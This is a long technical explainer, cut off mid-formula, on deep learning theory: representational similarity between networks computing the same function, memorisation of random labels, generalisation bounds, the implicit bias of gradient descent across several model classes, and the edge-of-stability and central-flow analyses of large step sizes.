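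Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. In the two-weight network, adding 0.1 to w₁ raises the output for input 1 from 1 to 1.1 if the weights are (1, 1), and from 1 to 11 if they are (0.01, 100). Independent noise of variance σ² in both weights raises the expected loss by (σ²/2)(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴/2. On the curve, this increase is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For the larger networks, Braun and colleagues prove that only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise the expected loss when the noise is suitably scaled in each layer. They deliberately assume nothing about the learning algorithm, so these theorems identify the robust solutions but do not show that gradient descent finds them.

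ReLU networks can also compute the same function with different hidden activity, although no comparable classification exists for them. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activity on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. They required only that the predicted digit stay the same for every training image, which is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs themselves the same. In a separate test, they used changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding idle units, and these also produced task-agnostic similarity matrices. As in the linear case, the altered networks had the same test error as the originals, but adding noise to the weights made most of them deteriorate faster.

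All this weakens a common inference in neuroscience and machine learning, that similar hidden activity implies similar function. Braun and colleagues simulated linear networks and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which classes the two solutions came from, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

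How different the elephant is from a tidier solution depends on the measure. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. Similar representations can support the same answers on any task that the input determines. But equal performance on one task doesn't make two representations similar, because two networks can be equally good at telling cats from dogs while one discards the background and the other discards the colour of the fur. By this definition, the elephant is similar to any other solution to the hierarchy task, since multiplying by an invertible matrix turns one into the other without losing information.

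### When outputs constrain the last hidden layer

A similar result holds for the many classifiers and language models that give each label y a score h(x) · g(y), where h(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer and g(y) is the label's list of output weights. If two such networks give all labels the same softmax probabilities on all inputs, a single invertible matrix converts the last-layer activity of one into that of the other. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from this known theorem.

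If two networks assign the same probabilities to the labels, the differences between their scores are also the same, so h(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) is equal in both networks for every label y and a fixed reference label y₀. Stacking these difference vectors as rows, for as many labels as the layer has units, gives a square matrix, G for one network and G′ for the other. Then Gh(x) = G′h′(x) for every input x, and if G has an inverse, h(x) = G⁻¹G′h′(x).

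The theorem requires more labels than hidden units. GPT-2, an early language model, meets this condition because it has about 50,000 possible next tokens and at most a few thousand units in its last hidden layer. The digit classifier does not meet it, since it has ten labels and 100 hidden units. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer.

Separately trained networks never have exactly equal probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues show that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee that a linear map relates the networks' representations. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log-loss from using one network's probabilities in place of the other's. In their construction, the last layer has two dimensions, and the labels' weight vectors point in different directions around a circle. Each input's activity points close to the vector of its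 own label. A second network is arranged the same way, but with the labels in a different order around the circle. As the vectors get longer, both networks assign almost all the probability to the same label for each input, so the divergence goes to zero. The order around the circle stays different, and no linear map converts one arrangement into the other.

In a numerical version, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a similarity score that reaches 1 for linearly related representations never rose above 0.001. Two networks can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cross-entropy and still have unrelated last layers.

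Something similar happened in ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with a two-dimensional last layer. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another it lay between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the similarity score was 0.55. The example illustrates the mechanism more than it tests the theorem, because the two networks were not close in distribution (the divergence between them was about 1.1) and two dimensions leave unusually little room for arranging ten classes.

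A small divergence does not guarantee nearly linearly related representations, because labels with tiny probabilities contribute almost nothing to it, even though their scores hold much of the information about the geometry of the last layer. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores directly and proves that a small average squared difference between them implies nearly linearly related representations. The divergence bounds that squared difference only when multiplied by 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is the lowest probability that either network gives to any label. With 50,000 labels, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

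The difference shows up in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The 2026 experiments used bird images with 33 species labels and 33 attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could read the attribute from the teacher's last layer with 92% accuracy. Students that minimised the KL divergence identified the species with 93% accuracy, against the teacher's 91%, but a linear classifier could read the attribute from their last layers with only 6% accuracy, where guessing would give 3%. For students that matched the scores, that accuracy reached up to 75%. These were small networks, and the experiment has yet to be done with language models. Nielsen and colleagues also point out that other researchers have found linearly similar representations after ordinary cross-entropy training, although the loss does not guarantee this similarity, which may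 come from the learning dynamics.

### Different functions, same training outputs

The theorem about last layers assumes equal outputs on all inputs, but training controls outputs only on the training inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the best-known evidence of how little that can constrain the function. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random one and trained standard networks on the relabelled images, without changing the step size or other settings. Inception and AlexNet in the table are image networks that reuse the same small sets of weights across the picture. The figures are for training without explicit regularisation, and all four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

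| Network | Weights | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

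The networks memorised 50,000 random labels, which increased training time by only a small constant factor compared with the real labels. They could also fit labels to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and places one unit's threshold just before each input, so that each unit is on only for that input and those after it. The first unit's outgoing weight sets the output for the first input, the second unit's corrects the output for the second input without changing the first, and so on. For one numerical output on the CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped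 to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

The experiment ruled out several explanations of why networks generalise. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, two classical measures of how rich a set of functions is, give useful guarantees only for sets that cannot fit arbitrary labels. Uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much replacing one training example changes the result, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network that generalises from the one that memorises. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that we also cannot attribute generalisation to training reaching only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express, because the same training procedure reached the memorising networks. They add that the classical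 theorems remain true. A simple set of functions is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible data distribution, but a network can generalise well without such a guarantee.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects that none of this is peculiar to deep networks, since a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result. Wilson also argues that some long-established bounds survive it. One of them gives every possible function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is then at most the training error rate plus

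√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of examples. If P(h) halves with every extra bit needed to describe h, functions that compress well get strong guarantees. A network that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them, which pushes the added term above 1. The bound then correctly promises nothing.

Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the simplicity of an individual network can explain generalisation, because description length depends on the chosen encoding and they know of no theorem linking simplicity to generalisation. Wilson's bound is a theorem, but it holds for any weighting fixed in advance, even one that favours complicated functions. The guarantee comes from giving high weight to only a few functions, whether or not they are simple. The bound can certify a trained network that compresses well, but it does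 not explain why training arrived at that network when others fit the data equally well.

Two networks can fit the same training images equally well and still differ in test error. This follows from a variant of the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted every training label, true and false. Such a network classifies the images that kept their true labels perfectly, as does a network trained on clean data, but it gives wrong answers on the relabelled images and has a higher test error. A loss that measured only accuracy on the correctly labelled images would be the same for both networks.

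### How much regularisation removes

In practice, the training objective often includes terms besides the error. Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which can differ between points with the same outputs, so the argument from the two premises no longer applies directly. In the two-weight network, the penalty removes nearly all the freedom. For λ below 1, the combined objective has its minimum at two points, w₁ = w₂ = ±√(1 − λ), instead of along a curve. The penalty also changes the learned function to (1 − λ)x.

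The training loss leaves more undetermined in larger networks. In the hierarchy network of Braun and colleagues, the solutions with zero error form a set of 256 dimensions, one for each entry of an invertible 16 × 16 matrix applied to the hidden layer. Requiring the smallest possible weights determines the similarity matrix of the hidden activity but still allows any rotation of that activity. This leaves 120 dimensions, so what a single hidden unit encodes remains arbitrary.

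ReLU networks do not generally allow such rotations, but swapping two hidden units along with their weights still leaves the function and the total penalty unchanged. Splitting a feature between two units, as sometimes happened in Hinton's family-tree network, can also leave both unchanged. This happens if the layer has an unused unit and both copies get the original incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by 1/√2.

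Whether regularisation determines the function on new inputs is mostly an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues report that Inception and the perceptrons still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay on, although AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered the training accuracy on random labels from 95.2% to 87.8%. At the strengths used, then, weight decay mostly did not prevent memorisation. It may still matter when the labels are real, by favouring a better solution over a worse one.

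With real labels, weight decay raised test accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 and more on ImageNet. Without data augmentation, it raised Inception's CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%, whereas replacing Inception with a perceptron lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. On ImageNet, test accuracy was 59.8% with no regularisation, 67.2% with weight decay alone and 73.0% with data augmentation alone. Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as shifted crops, so the loss depends on the network's outputs for more inputs.

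Even a penalty that leaves exactly one solution may not leave a good one. In a model that is linear in its weights, with a given set of features, only one set of weights fits the data with the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues computed this solution for handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose to 390, so choosing the model with the smaller norm would have meant choosing the worse one. In such linear models, SGD that starts from zero weights and fits the data exactly reaches the smallest-norm solution without any penalty.

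## Which solution gradient descent selects in cases with proofs

The smallest-norm result for linear models is an example of implicit bias, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training process rather than the loss. For a few kinds of model, mathematicians have proved which solution gradient descent selects. The proofs get harder and their conclusions weaker as the models get closer to real networks.

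### Least squares

For a model with no hidden layer, f(x) = w · x, and half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for one example is the error times the input x. Every update therefore adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain such a combination.

If the model can fit the data, exactly one linear combination of the training inputs does so. Any other solution differs from it by a vector u with u · x = 0 for every training input x. Since u is perpendicular to every training input, it is also perpendicular to their combination, and by Pythagoras' theorem adding it makes the weight vector longer. Gradient descent from zero ends at this combination, so it selects the solution with the smallest norm.

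Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with target 5, so the solutions form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Every update is a multiple of (1, 2). From the origin, the weights reach (1, 2), which has norm 2.24. From (1, 0), they move in the same direction to (1.8, 1.6), which has norm 2.41. In general, gradient descent on this loss ends at the solution closest to its starting point. The endpoint is the same with η = 0.1, where each update halves the error, as with η = 0.2, where a single update removes it.

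If training starts from zero with η = 0.1 and stops after t updates, the weights are (1 − 2⁻ᵗ) times (1, 2). The same weights minimise the loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 5/(2ᵗ − 1), so stopping after three updates gives the same weights as training to convergence with λ ≈ 0.71. Ali and colleagues proved that with more examples, the strength of the equivalent penalty differs between directions in the data. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses their theorem as a test case.

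The smallest-norm solution can be wrong on new inputs. If the true rule is y = 5x₁, the weights (1, 2) fit the example but return 1 instead of 5 on the new input (1, 0). The solution that training selects also depends on the units of measurement. If the second input is recorded in units ten times smaller, the example becomes (1, 20), and training from zero gives weights of about (0.012, 0.249), which return about 0.012 on (1, 0).

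### Logistic regression

Classification is different because the usual losses have no minimum at finite weights when the data are linearly separable. Suppose each label y is +1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of w · x. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for an example with score s = y(w · x). The data are linearly separable if some w gives every training example a positive score. Doubling such a w lowers the loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound, but the predicted classes depend only on the direction of w.

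That direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary through the origin whose distance from the nearest training example is as large as possible. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t updates the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. For almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the growing first term eventually sets the direction. The theorem requires separable data and a constant step size below a limit that depends on the data. It holds for any starting weights, whereas in least squares the endpoint depends on the start.

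The proof uses the exponential tail of the loss. Once the scores are large, an example with score s contributes to the gradient in proportion to about e⁻ˢ, so an example with score 20 contributes about 1/22,000 as much as one with score 10. This disparity increases as the weights grow, until almost the whole gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors. The weights then grow in the direction of a sum of positive multiples of the vectors yx for these examples. The shortest vector ŵ is the only separator with this form.

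For instance, a dataset might have one example at (1, 0) with label +1 and another at (−3, −3) with label −1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which depends only on the nearer example. Early in training, however, the farther example contributes more to the gradient and increases both weights. If we replace the logistic loss with its tail e⁻ˢ, summed over the two examples, we can solve gradient flow by hand, starting from zero weights. The second weight levels off at (ln 8.5)/5 ≈ 0.43, while the first grows like ln t. Between times 1,000 and 1,000,000, the angle between w and the maximum-margin direction falls from about 3.5° to 1.8°, while the loss falls from about 0.001 to 0.000001.

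Convergence is similarly slow in the general theorem, where the error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t and the loss like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why continued training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors, even while its loss on held-out examples rises. That loss can rise because a larger weight vector increases the loss on each example the classifier still gets wrong.

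The separator that training approaches still depends on the shape of the loss's tail. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* shows that linear networks of any depth approach the maximum-margin separator for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the score, but not for losses with heavier tails. If the tail fell like 1/s, where s is the score, an example with twice the score would contribute a quarter as much to the gradient however large the weights became, so examples far from the boundary would keep influencing the separator's direction.

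The treatment of the bias term also affects which separator gradient descent selects. The bias b is usually treated as the weight of an added input that always equals 1. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then selects the separator with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², while the standard maximum-margin method minimises ‖w‖² alone. They also note that replacing gradient descent with Adam changes which separator training selects.

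### Homogeneous networks

Part of this argument extends to deep networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by cᴸ for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases has this property, because each layer contributes one factor of c. The predicted classes again depend only on the direction of the weights. Researchers compare directions using the normalised margin, which is the lowest score yf(x) on any training example, divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ.

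Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume that the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does, and that the training loss at some point becomes low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. They prove that, from then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow, and that it approaches the true normalised margin as training continues. Any direction in which the weights settle is a stationary point of the problem of minimising ½‖θ‖² while keeping every score at 1 or more.

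A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but it need not be one, just as a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum. Consider the network

f(x) = w₂ReLU(w₁x) + 2w₄ReLU(w₃x),

where the factor 2 is fixed, and train it on x = 1 with label +1. The largest possible normalised margin is 1, which the network attains when w₃ and w₄ are equal and positive and the other two weights are zero. If w₃ starts negative, however, the second unit is off and receives no gradient. From positive starting values, w₁ and w₂ then grow until they are nearly equal in proportion and dominate the norm. The normalised margin approaches only ½. This agrees with the theorem, since the limit is a stationary point, but it is half the best possible value.

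For ReLU networks, the theorem covers only gradient flow, because the version for gradient descent requires the output to depend smoothly on the weights, which ReLU rules out. The normalised margin compares a score with the size of the weights, so a large value guarantees some distance between the training examples and the boundary. Unlike in the linear case, the largest value does not guarantee the largest distance.

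Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks, which reuse small sets of weights across an image, on handwritten digits. With a step size of 0.01, the normalised margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, but was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. When the step size increased as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than any positive number in standard floating-point arithmetic. Ordinary training stops long before this, so the networks that practitioners use can be far from the limit that a theorem describes.

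### Conserved quantities and the size of the starting weights

When the weights converge to finite values, as they usually do with squared error, their starting values can affect which solution they reach. In the two-weight network, gradient flow conserves the difference w₁² − w₂². Weights that start at (2, 0) keep a difference of 4 and converge to about (2.06, 0.49), where w₁w₂ = 1. Weights that start at (0.1, 0.1) keep a difference of 0 and converge to (1, 1). Both networks begin with an output close to zero and learn to return their input unchanged, but after training the hidden activity is about twice as large in the first network.

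Similarly, in linear networks with any number of layers, gradient flow keeps the matrix Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ constant for each pair of neighbouring layers. Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2024), in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, call it the imbalance matrix and report that gradient descent with small steps approximately preserves it. The initial weights are balanced if all these matrices are zero.

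The size of the starting weights can also change the learned function. In the least-squares model, replace each weight with a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and train the u's and v's instead. The model can still represent every linear function. If every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value ε, each wᵢ still starts at zero, whatever ε is. Gradient flow conserves the product uᵢvᵢ, and it follows that each wᵢ moves in the same direction as in ordinary least squares but at a speed multiplied by

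4√(wᵢ² + 4ε⁴).

If ε is large, this factor is almost the same for all the weights, and training again finds the smallest-norm solution. If ε is tiny, the factor is roughly proportional to the weight's current size, so a weight that becomes larger than the others early in training then grows much faster than they do.

Solving the equations for the example w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 gives (1.00, 2.00) with ε = 10 and (0.016, 2.49) with ε = 0.01. The second solution is close to (0, 2.5), which minimises |w₁| + |w₂| and uses only one input. On the new input (1, 0), the first model returns 1 and the second returns 0.016, although both had the same data and loss and computed the same function at the start.

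Min and colleagues present a general theorem behind this example. For certain networks, gradient flow ends at the solution nearest the starting function, under a measure of distance that depends on the starting weights. For smaller starting weights, this measure shifts from one based on squares towards one based on absolute values, which favours sparse solutions. The type of sparsity depends on the architecture. With small starting weights, a linear convolutional network favours functions that use few frequencies, while the network above favours functions that use few inputs. Min and colleagues note that the proof works only for very specific architectures.

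### Matrix factorisation and low rank

Researchers have disagreed even about how to describe which solutions gradient descent favours in matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a matrix W from a few of its entries or from other linear measurements. They write W = W₂W₁, with both factors square so that W can have any rank, and run gradient flow on the factors from small initial values. The resulting W tends to have low rank, although the loss does not penalise high rank.

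The reason resembles the one for sparse weights. From a balanced start, each singular value of W changes at a rate proportional to its own size. Min and colleagues exactly solve a symmetric case in which all the entries are known, and in their solution large components of the target appear long before small ones. If the data do not fully determine W, components that the data do not strongly reinforce can remain tiny.

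In 2017, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow from a vanishingly small start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues later refuted the general conjecture.

Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen showed that minimizing a norm can completely fail to predict the solution gradient descent selects. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries must be 1, whose lower-right entry must be 0, and whose upper-left entry x is free. The nuclear norm of the completed matrix is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0. If W starts balanced and with a positive determinant, its determinant stays positive, because each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its size and so cannot reach zero in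 finite time. A positive determinant means that x times the lower-right entry exceeds the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the lower-right entry approaches 0 and that product approaches 1, x must therefore grow without limit in size.

Every norm of W then goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while W gets closer and closer to having rank 1. At x = 100, the singular values of the completed matrix are about 100 and 0.01. Razin and Cohen concluded that rank describes the preference better than any norm. Their example supports this, but it does not provide a general formula for the solution that gradient flow selects.

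### ReLU regression

The kind of general rule that holds for least squares fails for nonlinear regression with even a single ReLU unit. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir studied f(x) = ReLU(w · x) with squared error and used three examples in three dimensions to show that no function of w, apart from trivial ones, is always smallest at the solution that gradient flow selects. They also proved that the selected weights are at most twice as far from the starting weights as the nearest solution is. Other researchers proved that gradient flow does find the smallest-norm solution when the training inputs are exactly perpendicular to one another.

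*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the intermediate case, in which the inputs are random and have so many dimensions that they are almost perpendicular. It uses gradient descent with small but finite steps, starting from small weights at which the unit is on for every example. With high probability, the unit then stays on for all the examples with positive targets and switches off for those with negative targets, for which 0 is the closest output it can give. From then on, training is ordinary least squares on the examples with positive targets.

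The final weights are close to the smallest-norm solution but not equal to it. In the first update the unit is still on for the negative examples, so they change the weights too, and later updates do not undo this. The distance between the two solutions is of order √(n/D), where n is the number of examples and D is the total variance of the inputs (the number of dimensions, if each has variance 1). Lai and colleagues therefore describe the solutions as very close in high dimensions. But here the norm of the smallest-norm solution is also of order √(n/D), so the distance need not shrink relative to the size of the weights.

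The starting weights also have to be favourable. In their simulations, which started from random weights, if the unit was initially off for an example with a positive target, it stayed off, and training ended in a local minimum that did not fit that example. They prove that if there is one positive and one negative output unit, and both start on for every example, one unit fits the positive targets and the other fits the negative ones.

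### Wide networks with noise

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) analyzes much larger networks, with one hidden ReLU layer, trained on squared error using SGD with weight decay and random noise added to the updates. In the limit of infinite width, the noise removes the influence of the starting weights, and training settles into a single distribution of weights, unlike in the two-weight network under gradient flow, where the starting weights determine the final ones.

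As the noise then goes to zero, the incoming weights and biases of the hidden units line up along a finite number of directions. Units that share a direction can be merged into one, so a finite network can compute the same function as the infinite one. The function is piecewise linear, and its pieces meet along at most 2P − 1 hyperplanes, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups, including leaving all of them on one side. For ten points in a plane, with no three on a line, P is 46, so the pieces meet along at most 91 hyperplanes.

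This limit grows quickly and can exceed 10²³ for a thousand points in ten dimensions, far more units than any real network has. The proof also requires weight decay, so the preference for few directions comes partly from the loss itself. The theorem shows how training can discard most of a wide network's capacity, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of directions is not enough to guarantee generalisation.

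### Networks used in practice

Most of these theorems do not cover modern networks. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are not homogeneous, because the outputs of their residual connections and attention layers do not scale by a fixed power of the weights. Most of the proofs also assume small steps, but large steps themselves affect which solution gradient descent selects.

Rudoler and colleagues therefore tried to estimate implicit regularisation from trained networks. They assumed that the final weights minimise the loss plus an unknown penalty R. At such a minimum, the gradient of R cancels the gradient of the loss, so they searched a family of candidate penalties, such as λ‖θ‖² for different values of λ, for the one whose gradient came closest to doing this. In deep ReLU networks trained with known penalties on the weights, the method recovered penalties of intermediate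 strength quite accurately. It also recovered the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression.

It worked less well for dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off hidden units during training. In linear models, dropout acts like a squared-norm penalty that adapts to the data. But when Rudoler and colleagues used dropout to train fairly small nonlinear networks to classify handwritten digits, the best penalty of the form λ‖θ‖² accounted for only a small part of the gradient. When they retrained the networks with this penalty instead of dropout, test performance did not return to its original level.

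Their method also cannot detect a choice among exact minima of the loss. At the least-squares solution (1, 2), the loss gradient is zero, so the best estimate is λ = 0, even though gradient descent from the origin selected the solution with the smallest norm.

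## How step size, noise and the optimiser change the result

Most proofs about implicit bias assume infinitely small steps, exact gradients and plain gradient descent. Training in practice usually uses large steps, small random batches and an optimiser that rescales the gradient. Each of these choices can change which solution training reaches.

### The stability threshold

Consider a single weight x with the loss L(x) = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

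x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which for positive S means S < 2/η. Above that threshold, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. Each step multiplies the weight by −0.9 at S = 19 and by −1.1 at S = 21.

A quadratic loss with many weights splits into separate problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and gradient descent is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η. Any smooth loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum, so gradient descent cannot normally settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

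At a zero-loss solution of the two-weight network, the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. Because w₁w₂ = 1, one eigenvalue is zero, along the curve of solutions, and the other is w₁² + w₂². The sharpness is therefore about 4.47 at the solution near (2.06, 0.49) and 2 at (1, 1). With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so the first solution is unstable and the second is stable.

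Gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at the first of these solutions. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 moves from (2, 0) to (2, 1), (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.75), then converges to about (1.46, 0.68), where the sharpness is 2.61. The network computes the same function in both cases, but the step size has changed its weights and hidden activity.

Every solution of this network has a sharpness of at least 2, so none is stable when η is above 1. For a chain of L weights multiplied together, the smallest possible sharpness of a solution is L. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives more general lower bounds that also grow with depth.

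### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness usually does not stay below 2/η throughout the training of a neural network, so this usually cannot be the reason gradient descent works. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained an image network on part of CIFAR-10 with full gradients, squared error and η = 0.01, which put the threshold at 200.

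At first the sharpness rose, reaching 200 after about 2,900 updates. The two-weight network's sharpness also rises, from 0.99 at (0.1, 0.1) to 2 at (1, 1). Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening and note that it has no theoretical explanation for deep networks in general.

Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector. The oscillations grew, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and the loss rose. The sharpness then dropped quickly below 200 and the oscillations faded. Similar cycles followed for the rest of training. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness stays near the threshold while the loss falls over the long run.

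The quadratic calculation cannot explain the drop, because it treats the curvature as constant. Alex Damian and colleagues found the explanation in the next term of the expansion. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the top eigenvector and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term changes sign whenever x does, so it drives the oscillation but mostly cancels over successive updates. The last term contains x², so its sign stays the same. Every update therefore includes a small step down the gradient of the sharpness, and larger oscillations make that step larger.

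The two-weight network goes through the whole cycle when it starts at (2.06, 0.49) with η = 0.5. The initial error, w₁w₂ − 1, is only 0.009, but it changes sign at every update and at first grows by about a quarter each time, reaching a size of 0.41 after 21 updates. Each update also shrinks w₁² − w₂² by the factor 1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 1)², whatever the sign of the error. After those 21 updates, the solution with the same w₁² − w₂² as the current weights has a sharpness below 4, so the oscillation dies away and the weights settle at about (1.79, 0.56), where the sharpness is 3.52.

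### The central flow

The individual steps at the edge of stability are erratic, but their average follows a smooth path. Cohen and colleagues model this path with a differential equation that they call the central flow. When one eigenvalue is at the threshold, averaging the expansion above over the oscillation gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of x². They then choose the only value of σ² that keeps the sharpness at 2/η:

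σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖².

If the sharpness is below the threshold, or if following −∇L would lower it, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. Otherwise, the extra term removes the part of the gradient step that would raise the sharpness. When several eigenvalues reach the threshold together, a matrix describing the oscillations in all those directions replaces σ².

In the central flow, a larger step size η has two effects. It makes training faster, and it confines the path to a smaller region, where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Only this confinement changes which solution training can reach.

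Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with gradient descent on several architectures. The two stayed close in weight space over long runs, while gradient flow moved steadily away from gradient descent after the sharpness reached 2/η. The central flow also predicted the average loss and the size of the oscillations. It was less accurate with very large steps and after sudden spikes, and small errors accumulated more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. The experiments used full gradients, so they do not test the theory on minibatch training.

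The original derivation of the central flow was informal, and two papers from 2026 give it a firmer basis. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) considers a loss g + εh, where g forms a steep valley and the small term εh pushes the weights along its floor. The oscillation across the valley takes a few updates, the rise and fall of its amplitude takes about 1/√ε updates, and movement along the floor takes about 1/ε. The central flow emerges as the limit when ε goes to zero. The paper does not prove convergence, so Berthier describes the result as a formal calculation with strong supporting evidence.

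The calculation also assumes that the path stays in the stable part of the valley, and Berthier notes that artificial losses can violate this. With g = ½yx² and h = −y, for example, the curvature across the valley is y. If x starts at exactly zero, it never oscillates, and y rises past 2/η.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow from a function of two successive weight settings:

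A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

Setting the gradient of A with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is one step of gradient descent. Setting the gradient with respect to w′ to zero gives the step from w′ back to w. The stationary points of A are therefore the points where gradient descent does not move and the pairs of points it alternates between forever. A also yields rod flow, a model that follows the midpoint of successive steps and the distance between them. It is more detailed than the central flow because it reproduces the rise and fall of the oscillations, which the central flow averages away. Regis and Chewi extend both models to optimisers with momentum, including Adam, and find that they track training on representative networks.

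### Spreading a feature across pathways

A large step size can also change a network's internal structure. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, study linear networks that sum the outputs of H parallel pathways, each with L layers. Under gradient flow from small starting weights, the pathway with a slight head start grows fastest and ends up representing an entire feature (one singular direction of the target map), while the others stay near zero.

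If pathway h carries the amount σₕ of the feature, and each pathway's layers are balanced, the feature contributes

L Σₕ σₕ^(2 − 2/L)

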